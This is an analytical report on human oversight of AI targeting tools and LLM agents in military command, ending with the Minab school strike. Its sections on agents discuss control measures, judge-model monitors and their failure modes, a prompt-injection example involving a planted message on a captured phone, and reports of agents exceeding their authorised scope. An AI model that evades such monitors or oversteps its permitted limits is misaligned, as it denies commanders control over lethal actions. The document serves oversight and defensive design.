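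These participants deferred far more often than the cadets or the public in the aircraft experiment, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. Part of the gap may also exist because participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, while those in the drone task had to rely on a fading memory. If so, letting a reviewer reopen the original evidence after she reads the recommendation would help more than telling her to be sceptical.

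People's own reports of their independence are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, several participants wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. But someone who did follow it blindly might not notice or admit it.

None of these experiments had serving officers use a language model. The closest evidence is an anecdote from the Army War College exercise, in which a team spent half an hour building on a model's flawed plan.

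### Countermeasures and what they cost

The table uses the same invented headquarters as before, where 38 reviewers spend 167 hours a day on 1,000 recommendations. The amounts are assumptions chosen to show the scale of each cost.

| Countermeasure | Assumed amount | Extra hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the model's answer | 2 minutes on every case | 33 |
| Second reviewer on every case | 10 minutes each | 167 |
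| Second reviewer on high-risk cases only | 10 minutes on 100 cases | 17 |
| Planted errors | 20 cases at 10 minutes | 3 |
| Practice without the tool | One eight-hour shift a month for each reviewer | 10 |
| Training on known failures | Two days every three months for each reviewer | 7 |

Together, the measures add about 70 hours, or 42%, not counting a second reviewer on every case. Little of that time delays a strike. Having the reviewer judge first delays each decision by two minutes, and a second reviewer adds no delay if both work at the same time. Practice and training happen off shift, so they require more staff but don't delay decisions.

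**Judging first** means that the reviewer sees the image and the reports and records her own answer before opening the model's, which deals directly with framing. But everyone in the Holbrook experiments judged first, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed, so judging first isn't enough. The experiments can't show whether it helped a little, because nobody in them saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overreliance. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request.

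A headquarters could go further and require a reviewer who changes her answer to name the evidence that changed it. The fact that the model gave a different answer would not count. This rule is untested, but it would give her a reason to return to the file and leave a record of both answers.

**A second reviewer** helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%. But if half of the missed errors are invisible in the file, because the patrol report about the hay never reached it, both reviewers miss those and the pair misses about 11%. Showing the second reviewer the model's summary and the first reviewer's approval makes their judgments even less likely to be independent. She should start from the raw evidence, preferably without knowing what anyone else decided. The Patriot commanders' "second look" met neither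 condition, because it gave nobody new evidence and depended on an officer knowing which mode the system was in.

**Planted errors** are false recommendations that a tester adds to the queue. They give reviewers a reason to expect mistakes when real ones are rare, and they measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Research on automation with varying accuracy suggests that people stay more alert when they meet errors, but it didn't test planting errors in a targeting queue. Too many planted errors could lead reviewers to distrust good advice. The more serious danger is that a reviewer approves a planted target and someone acts on it. A flag that an operator can clear by mistake is too weak a barrier, as the F/A-18 case suggests. The planted cases should use locations where there is nothing to hit, and the software should be unable to pass them to a weapon.

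Practicing without the tool maintains the skill staff need to check its output, and to do the work themselves when the software fails or a supplier withdraws it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got none right. This doesn't prove that practice makes reviewers better at telling good advice from bad, because confident people may simply be more stubborn. The practice cases need known answers and prompt feedback, or analysts will repeat their mistakes.

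**Training on known failures** should use cases that the model has got wrong in its current configuration. The Tornado inquiry criticised training that covered generic threats but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that people involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, that units be certified regularly, and that each unit have a "responsible AI officer" to spread new information and report mishaps. It also warns that language models can state falsehoods confidently and invent justifications, which a general course on automation is unlikely to cover. The cadets' results are consistent with training helping, but no experiment described here compared trained with untrained officers. Somebody also has to compile a new list of failures whenever a supplier replaces the model.

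A serious objection to these measures is that they ask operators to make up for bad design. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and wants certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot supports the argument. Hawley's main complaint was that its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the system's logic. Training cannot give a crew a control that the designers left out. An overseer who inherits a finished system can still change the roster, the training and the order of the screens. But she should report a missing "send back for more evidence" button as a defect rather than expect reviewers to work around it.

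### Testing the person and the model together

A person working with a model can perform worse than the person would alone. Participants in the Holbrook experiments were more accurate before they heard the robot than after it disagreed with them. Yet a force normally tests the model and trains the person, then assumes that the two together will be at least as good as either.

The test needs old cases whose true answers came from something other than the model, such as a later ground inspection. The tester randomly assigns reviewers to groups, some that see only the raw evidence and others that also see the model's recommendation. No reviewer sees the same case twice. Everyone works with the usual queue and deadline, because a reviewer who catches errors when given an hour may not catch them with ten minutes and 60 cases waiting.

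Suppose, with invented results, that the model recommended all 200 vehicles in a test as launchers and was wrong about 60 of them.

| Who decides | Errors caught, out of 60 | Correct recommendations rejected, out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 |
| Person alone | 42 | 28 |
| Person who sees the recommendation first | 21 | 7 |
| Person who judges first, then sees it | 36 | 12 |

Unaided reviewers caught 42 errors, so the files contained enough evidence to expose at least that many. Reviewers who saw the recommendation first caught half as many from the same files. That drop of 21 directly measures lost independence, and more evidence in the files wouldn't fix it. But the recommendation also helped by reducing the number of real launchers that reviewers rejected from 28 to seven.

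The test contains far more errors than normal work, so the tester has to convert the results. If 10% of real recommendations are wrong, then out of every 1,000:

| Who decides | Wrong targets approved | Real targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 0 |
| Person alone | 30 | 180 |
| Person who sees the recommendation first | 65 | 45 |
| Person who judges first, then sees it | 40 | 77 |

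No row has both the fewest wrong targets approved and the fewest real targets lost, so a commander needs the test results to choose between them. For strikes on buildings with families inside, she might well prefer to have the person judge alone, which leads to the fewest wrong targets approved but the most real ones lost. For radar stations in empty desert, she might accept showing the person the recommendation first.

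The model recommended every vehicle in this example, so the test can't detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their experiment. The tester closes this gap by adding footage containing launchers that the model failed to flag and counting how many each group finds.

When reviewers record an answer both before and after seeing the model's, the daily log provides a simpler check. Reviewers should switch to the model's answer more often when their first answer was wrong than when it was right. If they switch about equally often in both cases, they are following the model rather than the evidence. Even in the Holbrook experiments, people were more likely to change their first answer when it was wrong.

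### How many planted errors are enough

A team that catches all 60 planted errors could still have a true miss rate above zero, because a team that misses a few errors in every hundred will sometimes catch 60 in a row. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Since that is less than one in 20, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%.

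To get the upper limit down to 1%, the team has to catch about 300 planted errors in a row, because a team that misses 1% of errors would have only about a 4.9% chance of doing that (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no misses is 3 divided by the number of planted errors. At 20 a day, 60 errors take three days and 300 take 15.

One miss in 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%, and three misses raise it to about 12%. A headquarters that demands a perfect score will also fail nearly half of the teams whose true miss rate is only 1%, because each has a 55% chance of catching all 60 errors. It makes more sense to set the highest acceptable miss rate first, based on the harm a missed error would do, and then choose a test large enough to detect a rate above it.

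The arithmetic holds only if the 60 errors are separate and resemble the real ones. If all 60 involve hay lorries, the test measures only whether people recognise hay lorries. A team score can also hide a weak reviewer. If ten reviewers see six errors each, someone who misses 20% of errors still has about a 26% chance of catching all six.

It is better to spread planted errors over ordinary shifts than to put them in one session. Reviewers need to know that errors are planted, but not when. Those who know they are being tested look harder, and those who notice that 30% of the cases are wrong become suspicious of everything. Adding 20 planted cases to a queue of 1,000 real ones barely changes what reviewers expect.

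### What a test cannot show about war

Planted errors are mistakes that a tester thought of. An enemy who disguises a launcher as a school bus, or the reverse, is trying to cause a mistake that nobody has thought of. Real errors can also occur together. On the night of the Tornado shooting, a silent IFF failure, broad criteria, missing codes and delayed communications equipment coincided, and testing each fault separately would probably not have predicted the result.

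War also changes how often alarms are genuine. A crew that trains against frequent missile attacks learns to fire quickly, and that habit becomes dangerous once nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Fear and lack of sleep are also hard to reproduce in tests. Holbrook and colleagues say their task wasn't particularly stressful and doesn't resemble real military procedures. People under fire might defer more to the machine because they have no energy to question it, or they might defer less, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

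CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about war is scarce. It recommends that commanders authorise these tools only for a set time, place and context. Test results should be limited in the same way. If a team passed in daylight, in a rural area, with last spring's model, a commander can't infer from that how it will do at night in a city with a new model.

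A bad test result is a more reliable guide to performance in combat than a good one. If rested reviewers in a quiet room miss a third of the planted errors, they will probably do no better under rocket fire. The commander can then add reviewers or narrow the model's use before the first real case.

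## Overseeing agents that choose their own steps

In the examples so far, the model does set jobs at points in the loop that people chose, such as writing up a detection or drafting three options. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools and memory that plans and carries out steps toward a goal, and it picks many of its jobs itself. A reviewer can still open every document behind the agent's recommendation, but the agent chose which documents to look for.

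### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that acts on what it writes. Suppose an officer types "Find out what this lorry is."

1. The software gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a search of patrol reports or a request to move a drone.
2. The model writes a plan, then a request to use one of the tools.
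3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next request, which may follow the plan or depart from it.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes that it has reached the goal or the software stops it.

Many agents also save notes for later tasks, and some hand parts of a job to other agents.

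Because each result shapes the next request, an early mistake can send the whole search in the wrong direction. If every step has a 99% chance of being right and no later step repairs a mistake, a 50-step chain has about a 60% chance of being free of mistakes (0.99⁵⁰). Real agents sometimes notice and fix their errors, so the figure is only an illustration. To guard against such compounding errors, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), an unbuilt design for the Brazilian armed forces, recommends that people check intermediate results and limit how long an agent runs unsupervised.

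### What the Pentagon has said it will build

On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", the risk that a model does something other than what people want.

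The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June. In its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". They also say the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents, supply some of the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will include "predictive targeting" and that people will have supervisory roles.

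The assurance about selecting and striking covers only two steps of the kill chain. The agents can still choose which vehicles to investigate, which reports to compare and which options a commander sees. "Supervisory" usually describes a person on the loop, so it is an odd word for someone who makes every decision. An overseer would need a list of the steps that a person must approve, and neither account contains one.

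How good agents are at this work is disputed. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites the software executive Vishal Sikka, who argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computing per token and will therefore produce falsehoods on tasks that need more. An agent gets around part of this limit by passing calculations to ordinary programs. Measured progress has been fast. According to War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, in 2023 models had an even chance of completing tasks that take human experts four minutes, and they now have the same chance on tasks that take experts more than 16 hours. But Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, then failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander normally assumes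 that a captain who can plan a river crossing can also read a map, but she can't assume that an agent that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at an easier one.

### How judgment moves from people to the agent

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, an ethics researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes the most direct argument that agents and human control are incompatible. Davidovic claims that the features that make agents useful for combining data and managing battles also make human judgment ineffective in the parts of the kill chain where agents are used.

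Her main example is sensor fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one picture. A radar measures a vehicle at 45 mph while a camera tracker measures one at 38 mph. Older software needs a rule engineers wrote for that pair of sensors, or it may show two vehicles. An agent with information that the force is tracking lorries in open country can infer that a time delay and a difference in viewing angle explain the gap, and show one vehicle. The operator gets a cleaner map if the inference is right, but if there were really two lorries, the map omits one and the operator doesn't know there was anything to decide.

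Davidovic traces the problem to four features. The table condenses her account.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What people no longer settle |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor to look, without asking anyone | When the evidence is good enough, and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | Combine images, calls and reports that nobody has put into a standard format | What conflicting evidence means |
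| Goal-orientation | Break an order into smaller goals and reorder them as events change | What the order requires at this moment |
| Dynamic memory | Use past observations and decisions to read new ones | Which past cases matter to this one |

Older software consults a person at points its designers fixed, such as when its confidence falls below 80%. An agent may have a record that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last week, and so proceed at a lower confidence or send a second sensor instead of consulting a person. Designers can write a rule for when the agent must consult someone, but if the model applies the rule, it also has to interpret it.

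A goal-oriented agent may depart from the commander's intent. Given the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it may create smaller goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. It does this without anyone rewriting the task list or confirming that the new one is still what the commander meant. The agent's memory makes its choices harder to check. It may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer because it has linked one of them to an earlier ambush. She can't easily tell whether it had information she lacked or made a mistake.

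Davidovic argues that people lose two kinds of authority: the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and the right and duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. She proposes that any standard of human control must at least require human judgment to be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. The reason the force struck one lorry and not another usually lies in how the data was sorted and combined. If an agent did that, no person's judgment is a key part of the explanation. She concludes that using such agents to fuse data in lethal operations can't satisfy the UN draft's "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

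Her cases are partly projections. She writes that it is unclear how far such uses have got. She models her example on Lattice, battle-management software by the company Anduril, but says there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its centre. The January strategy, which she quotes, and the launch of Agent Network after her article came out show what the Pentagon wants from agents, but not how the agents behave or how much they decide. Vendors claim to be building at least some of what she describes. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, a blog post for the company Scale AI, describe a system in which an unusual reading from a crude sensor immediately triggers a check by a better one, though a simple fixed rule could do that too.

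### Three objections and how well she answers them

Human judgment arguably enters when people design and test these agents, and Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide every step. But she thinks that an agent's changing goals and memory leave the designers' judgment too far removed from any particular result for their intent, or the commander's, to explain it.

Independent work on testing supports much of this reply. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) drew 240 testing practices from documents that mostly describe American, British and NATO methods. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, such as that the inputs are known beforehand and that a system stays the same until someone changes it, and argue that agents weaken all eight. For example, a naval agent may choose which ships and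 aircraft to query based on its own estimate of what information is missing. If a tester makes the weather worse, the agent may also consult different sources, so the tester can't tell which change affected the result. Richard and colleagues based their argument on the documents and ran no experiments, and classified programmes may do better. The strategy's 30-day target would also make test results outdated sooner. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, while the June announcement promises rigorous testing.

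Judgment before deployment still matters, and Davidovic's reply goes too far if it means otherwise. Richard and colleagues think testers can support narrower claims. One such claim might be that an agent never sends a drone outside a set area. A person who sets and tests that boundary has determined something the agent will not do, but Davidovic's point still holds for choices she hasn't made, such as which lorry the agent picks inside the area.

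Another objection is that people can watch the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who call for human judgment. She answers that there is too much data, and the model is too unpredictable, for people to monitor it live, so another AI would have to do it. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

Nobody can follow every step an agent takes, but a person may not need to. Suppose an agent makes 400 tool requests in 90 minutes, of which 380 only read data and 20 move a drone. An officer who had to approve all 400 would have 13.5 seconds for each. If she approves only the 20 that move a drone, she has four and a half minutes for each. This gives her real control over the drones, but not over how the agent interprets the data it reads.

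A force can also slow its agents down. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank says that people check the agents' work daily and decide task by task what an agent may do alone, and that for now all of it has a human in the loop. TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that he said in August that no agent was allowed to accept risk on its own behalf. Eubank is describing his own programme, however, and cyber work differs from targeting. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the same command is also seeking an attack tool that must work with "minimal human oversight". A force can therefore supervise its agents closely, but it can also give up that supervision when a mission seems to require it.

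The most common objection is that a human makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic replies with an analogy in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. The officer's omission explains this mistake, and the prosecutor's signature on the charges explains very little. A commander who reasons from evidence that an agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

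This argument holds for a commander who sees only the agent's file. It is weaker for some other final decisions made by people, because prosecutors can make their own inquiries and defence lawyers look for the kind of evidence the officer withheld. If a reviewer has a separate search that lists every nearby report, judges the raw evidence before seeing the agent's answer, and sometimes rejects a target as a result, her judgment helps to explain why the force struck one lorry and spared another. Davidovic accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks of object-recognition software, which also affects what people see. Her argument is strongest for questions that no independent evidence could settle in the time available, such as whether seven vehicles are one convoy or two.

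One objection is that commanders already rely on staff whose thinking they can't inspect, and rarely know which reports an analyst set aside. A War on the Rocks essay argues for treating agents the same way, as subordinates whom officers command by intent and qualify on real missions. But when an analyst sets a report aside, a person has judged it and can answer for that decision. The essay concedes that a commander who gives orders to agents doesn't pass accountability to them, and argues that she should own all the risk. As with authority that shifts to software, making her responsible doesn't restore human judgment to the fusion of reports.

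### Limits that the agent cannot interpret

Davidovic rejects a ban as unrealistic. Among other measures, she recommends building parts of the controlling software so that no language model interprets them. This is her most useful suggestion for an overseer, because it enforces limits separately from the instructions given to the model. If a commander types "stay inside sector 7", the model processes that sentence with the rest of its input and may give it too little weight. Ordinary software can compare the coordinates in every drone request with a boundary and refuse any request outside it, however the model interprets the commander's instruction.

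Such a check belongs at the point where the model's text becomes an action. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that block forbidden requests at that point. They also describe designs in which engineers verify the whole set of permissions before deployment, so the software only has to compare each request with it. This also gives some protection against enemy deception, since models can mistake text they retrieve for instructions. A message planted on a captured phone might read "search area moved 10 km north". The agent may act on it, but the software would still block the request to send the drone there. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their own agents had exceeded their authorised scope, which is another reason not to rely on agents to keep to their limits.

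Before the agent starts, a commander can limit the area, the duration, the types of object it may search for, and the tools it may use. SYNTHComm would also have commanders set constraints beforehand. Removing a tool is the most dependable limit. An agent with no connection to a weapon can't fire it, however it interprets its orders, although its report may still lead someone else to fire it.

Rules catch only the cases their writers defined. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A rule that permits reassigning units would permit both. Whoever writes the rule would have to anticipate the dangerous case, for example by requiring approval to move any unit assigned to the attack.

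The idea of an approved range of conditions comes partly from self-driving cars, whose makers state the weather, road types and speeds each car is designed for. Richard and colleagues doubt the idea transfers easily to command and control, because a battlefield is harder to describe in advance and an enemy will look for situations the description leaves out.

Permission to use an agent should also expire. A time limit on each task is easy to enforce, because the software can cancel the agent's access. The approval behind the task should expire too, because Richard and colleagues warn that an agent can change as its memory grows, even if its software version stays the same. In one of their scenarios, an agent passes a picture of the sea from one watch to the next, and the new officer can't tell which contacts somebody observed and which the agent inferred. Approval could therefore lapse when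 a supplier replaces the model, when anyone adds a tool, and after the agent has accumulated memory for a set period. A named person has to decide whether to renew it. With a new model every few weeks, that person will be under pressure to renew without testing.

Stopping an agent takes planning because it may have a drone in flight, four requests waiting and two other agents working on parts of the job. If the stop command is a message asking the model to finish, the model has to interpret it like any other instruction. It is safer for the software to cut off the agent's tools, cancel the waiting requests and stop the helper agents too. The equipment then needs something safe to do. A drone that loses its instructions over a convoy could circle, fly home or keep following the last vehicle, and the right choice depends on the mission. Stopping the agent also doesn't remove a false conclusion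 it has already copied into shared notes, and Richard and colleagues report that current systems often fail to correct every copy in time.

### One order, worked into limits

Davidovic imagines a commander who tells an agent that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and asks it to work out which. The agent reasons across the data from all the sensors and notices that three cameras picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes. The settings below are invented for a case in which the order is "Find the vehicle carrying the hostage" and five trucks left a village at dawn.

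| Limit | Setting | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 12 by 8 km around the road | Refuses drone requests outside it |
| Duration | 90 minutes | Ends the agent's access to every tool |
| Object type | Lorries, starting with the five from the village | Keeps all five on the screen until a person removes one |
| Tools | Search reports, calls and footage; move two drones, never below 1,500 metres | Offers no connection to weapons, patrols or other agents |
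| Checkpoint | Taking a drone off a lorry it is following | Holds the request until a named officer approves |
| Stop | One button, or loss of contact | Cancels waiting requests and gives the drone crew control, with both drones circling over the road |

The rule about the five lorries deals with the fusion problem. If the agent treats two radar tracks as one vehicle, the screen still shows five lorries, and the officer can see that one has no answer beside it.

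The order to "find" the hostage still leaves choices open, including how sure the agent must be. The commander might want to hear of a 60% chance if she is moving a patrol closer, but demand 95% before a raid. The blue that three cameras saw could be the hostage's jacket or a tarpaulin, which would also show up on all three. If the agent treats the three sightings as independent evidence, it will be far too confident.

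"The vehicle carrying the hostage" assumes that he is still in a vehicle. If his captors moved him into a house when the convoy stopped, an agent that keeps ranking lorries follows the order without serving its purpose. The order also omits the requirement that the captors not notice the search. The minimum altitude helps with that, but only because someone anticipated the need for it.

The greatest danger may come from how people use the agent's answer. Suppose the agent reports an 80% chance that a hostage is in the third of five lorries. An officer elsewhere who wants to destroy the convoy may take this to mean that the other four are safe to attack. But attacking them would have a 20% chance of hitting the lorry he is in, or less if he might not be in the convoy. The agent did what the commander asked, and its limits would not stop the strike because they apply only to the agent's own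 actions.

The commander can close some of these gaps by asking for a probability for each lorry, the evidence behind it and a warning if the hostage may have left, though the model still has to interpret those requests. For the most dangerous gap, she can have the targeting system's software refuse to target any of the five lorries until she lifts the block herself. No such block exists for how the model interprets the tarpaulin. Limits set in advance restrain an agent's initiative much better than its interpretation, so the reviewer still has to look at the footage.

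### Can machines monitor agents for people?

Ordinary software can monitor an agent for anything that a rule can define. For example, it can count the agent's requests, compare them with its usual pattern and raise an alarm if the agent suddenly queries ten times as many sources. Richard and colleagues recommend running the agent on the same task many times first, because its behaviour normally varies between runs and nobody can recognise an unusual run without knowing the normal range.

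Rules can't determine whether a series of reasonable-looking steps makes sense as a whole, so developers also use a second language model as a judge, which scores the record of the agent's actions against written criteria. Richard and colleagues cite work in which judging agents came close to human reliability on software tasks. But in the first expert-labelled test of judges for agents' actions, none did well on every type of task, and other researchers found that rewording the criteria without changing their meaning changed the verdicts. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. An overseer could respond by hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge.

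A judge built on the same model as the agent may share its errors. If both mistake a blue tarpaulin for a jacket, the judge won't catch the error. Using a different supplier's model reduces this risk, but the two models still need to be tested together. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model on its own complied in fewer than 3% of attempts. The experiment shows why testing an agent and its judge separately is not enough, although it studied a deliberate attack rather than a monitored agent.

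Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploration and sorting than to certifying a system. Sorting can greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose agents take 10,000 steps a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless steps. Reading the roughly 109 alerts at ten minutes each takes 18 hours, while reading every step would take nearly 1,700. The monitor still misses one harmful step. Because only about one alert in twelve is real, the readers may also start to dismiss alerts, so an overseer should test these readers with planted errors, as she would any other reviewer.

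Davidovic points out that supervising a monitoring agent means judging whether the agents work properly rather than judging the facts about a target, and that it calls for different training and different rules about who is responsible. A headquarters that moves its analysts to monitoring has to replace the judgments they used to make about vehicles.

A monitor cannot always tell a justified change from a mistake. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reorders priorities between headquarters. Its output would be identical whether it was responding to new intelligence or had misread what the commander wanted. In the hostage search, a monitor can report that the agent moved a drone from the second lorry to the third. The commander who gave the order should judge whether that move serves its purpose, so alerts about changed priorities should go to her, and the drone should stay where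 it is until she answers.

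## Recording decisions and investigating them afterwards

When a strike goes wrong, investigators have to work out what the people who approved it saw, what they did and why. If a language model helped, much of the evidence for this is lost unless the software saves it at the time. Suppose the battery fires on the lorry under the trees, and the lorry was carrying hay. Three weeks later, an investigator finds only a signature and a one-page brief in which the vehicle is listed as a launcher. She can't tell from these whether the model misread the evidence, never received the patrol report about the farmers, or included a caveat that somebody edited out.

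### What to save

| What to save | In the lorry case | What an investigator can then work out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, date of the last change | Whether the fault arrived with an update |
| Instructions | Standing instructions and the officer's request, word for word | Whether a line such as "expect launchers here" influenced the answer |
| Data shown, with its age | Drone image from 06:10, call from the night before | Whether the reviewer relied on old evidence |
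| Data available but not shown | Patrol report about the hay | Whether the search or the model left it out |
| Options offered and discarded | Three strikes, plus "leave it alone", which a planner deleted | What the commander could choose from |
| Time spent | Opened 06:14, approved 06:16, no links opened | Whether she could have checked anything |
| Changes and reasons | First answer "farm lorry", changed to "launcher" because of the call | Whether evidence or the model's label changed her mind |

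The age of the data is easy to record wrongly. A file can carry yesterday's date because a clerk copied it yesterday, even though the image inside is ten years old. The useful date is when someone last looked at the place itself.

Recording the model version matters more than it did with older software. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast earlier military AI, which did one task and stayed fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and on 1 May it went from one authorised supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight. If a log entry names only Maven, an investigator can't tell from it which model wrote the brief.

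Software can save nearly all of the record automatically, leaving the reviewer to type only her reasons. If that takes 30 seconds per case, 1,000 cases a day would add about eight hours, or 5%, to the 167 hours that ten-minute reviews take. Some reviewers will protect themselves by typing "consistent with reporting" every time, so the form should require them to name the decisive document. Someone outside the targeting cell should also hold a copy of the record that the cell can't alter. Because a complete record lists what the force can see, it would be valuable to an enemy and needs the same protection as the intelligence itself.

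### Why a rerun can mislead

Investigators need a record of the original output because the model may give a different answer when asked the same question again. The software picks each token partly by chance, and even setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the variation. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which a chip adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference occasionally changes a word, which can then change the rest of the answer.

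The system around the model will have changed too. The supplier may have retired that version of the model, someone may have edited the standing instructions, and an agent may have added three weeks of notes to its memory. A corrected database is the most misleading change, because if an analyst has since fixed the entry for the lorry, the model may now output "farm vehicle", and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the reviewer ignored good advice.

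Reruns can't establish what the reviewer saw on her screen that morning, but they are still useful if the headquarters kept the exact inputs and the supplier kept the model. Suppose the investigator runs the case 100 times. If the model identifies the vehicle as a launcher in 95 runs, it probably misreads this kind of evidence, and every headquarters that uses it needs a warning. If it does so in only five, the reviewer received an unusual answer, and asking the model several times would probably have revealed that.

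ARI argues that investigators could explain older systems' failures afterwards, but that this is much harder with software that engineers train rather than program. The Tornado inquiry supports the claim about older systems. It could identify the overly broad criteria that made the aircraft look like a missile, because someone had written them down.

### What happened at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said they could share only part of what they knew. By mid-October, the US government had not publicly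 accepted responsibility.

The death toll depends on the source. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 in March, and quoted a journalist who objected that every figure came from the Iranian government. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but he is also an official of one side in the war.

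According to the officials, old data did play a part. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and no one had ever corrected the site's military classification. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in the yard by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst logged changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

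The officials also blamed haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

The officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. If so, they may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the data was sound. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

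None of this shows that AI chose the school. The site went into Maven with its old classification and "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, which leaves open whether software or staff recommended it. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if they are right, that doesn't establish that a language model handled this site or, if one did, that the model made any difference.

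UN investigators reached a harsher legal conclusion in September. They said American forces had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was, which they considered worse than negligence. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

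### What is still unknown

The public doesn't know who put the school on the first day's list, what date the reviewers saw beside the intelligence, or how long they spent on it. A record like the one above would show all three.

Even the timing of the explosions is unclear. A munitions specialist quoted by Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought the school and the base had been hit at nearly the same moment, but a photo caption in the Fox News article mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the longer gap is right, investigators need to ask whether anyone could have called off the second missile.

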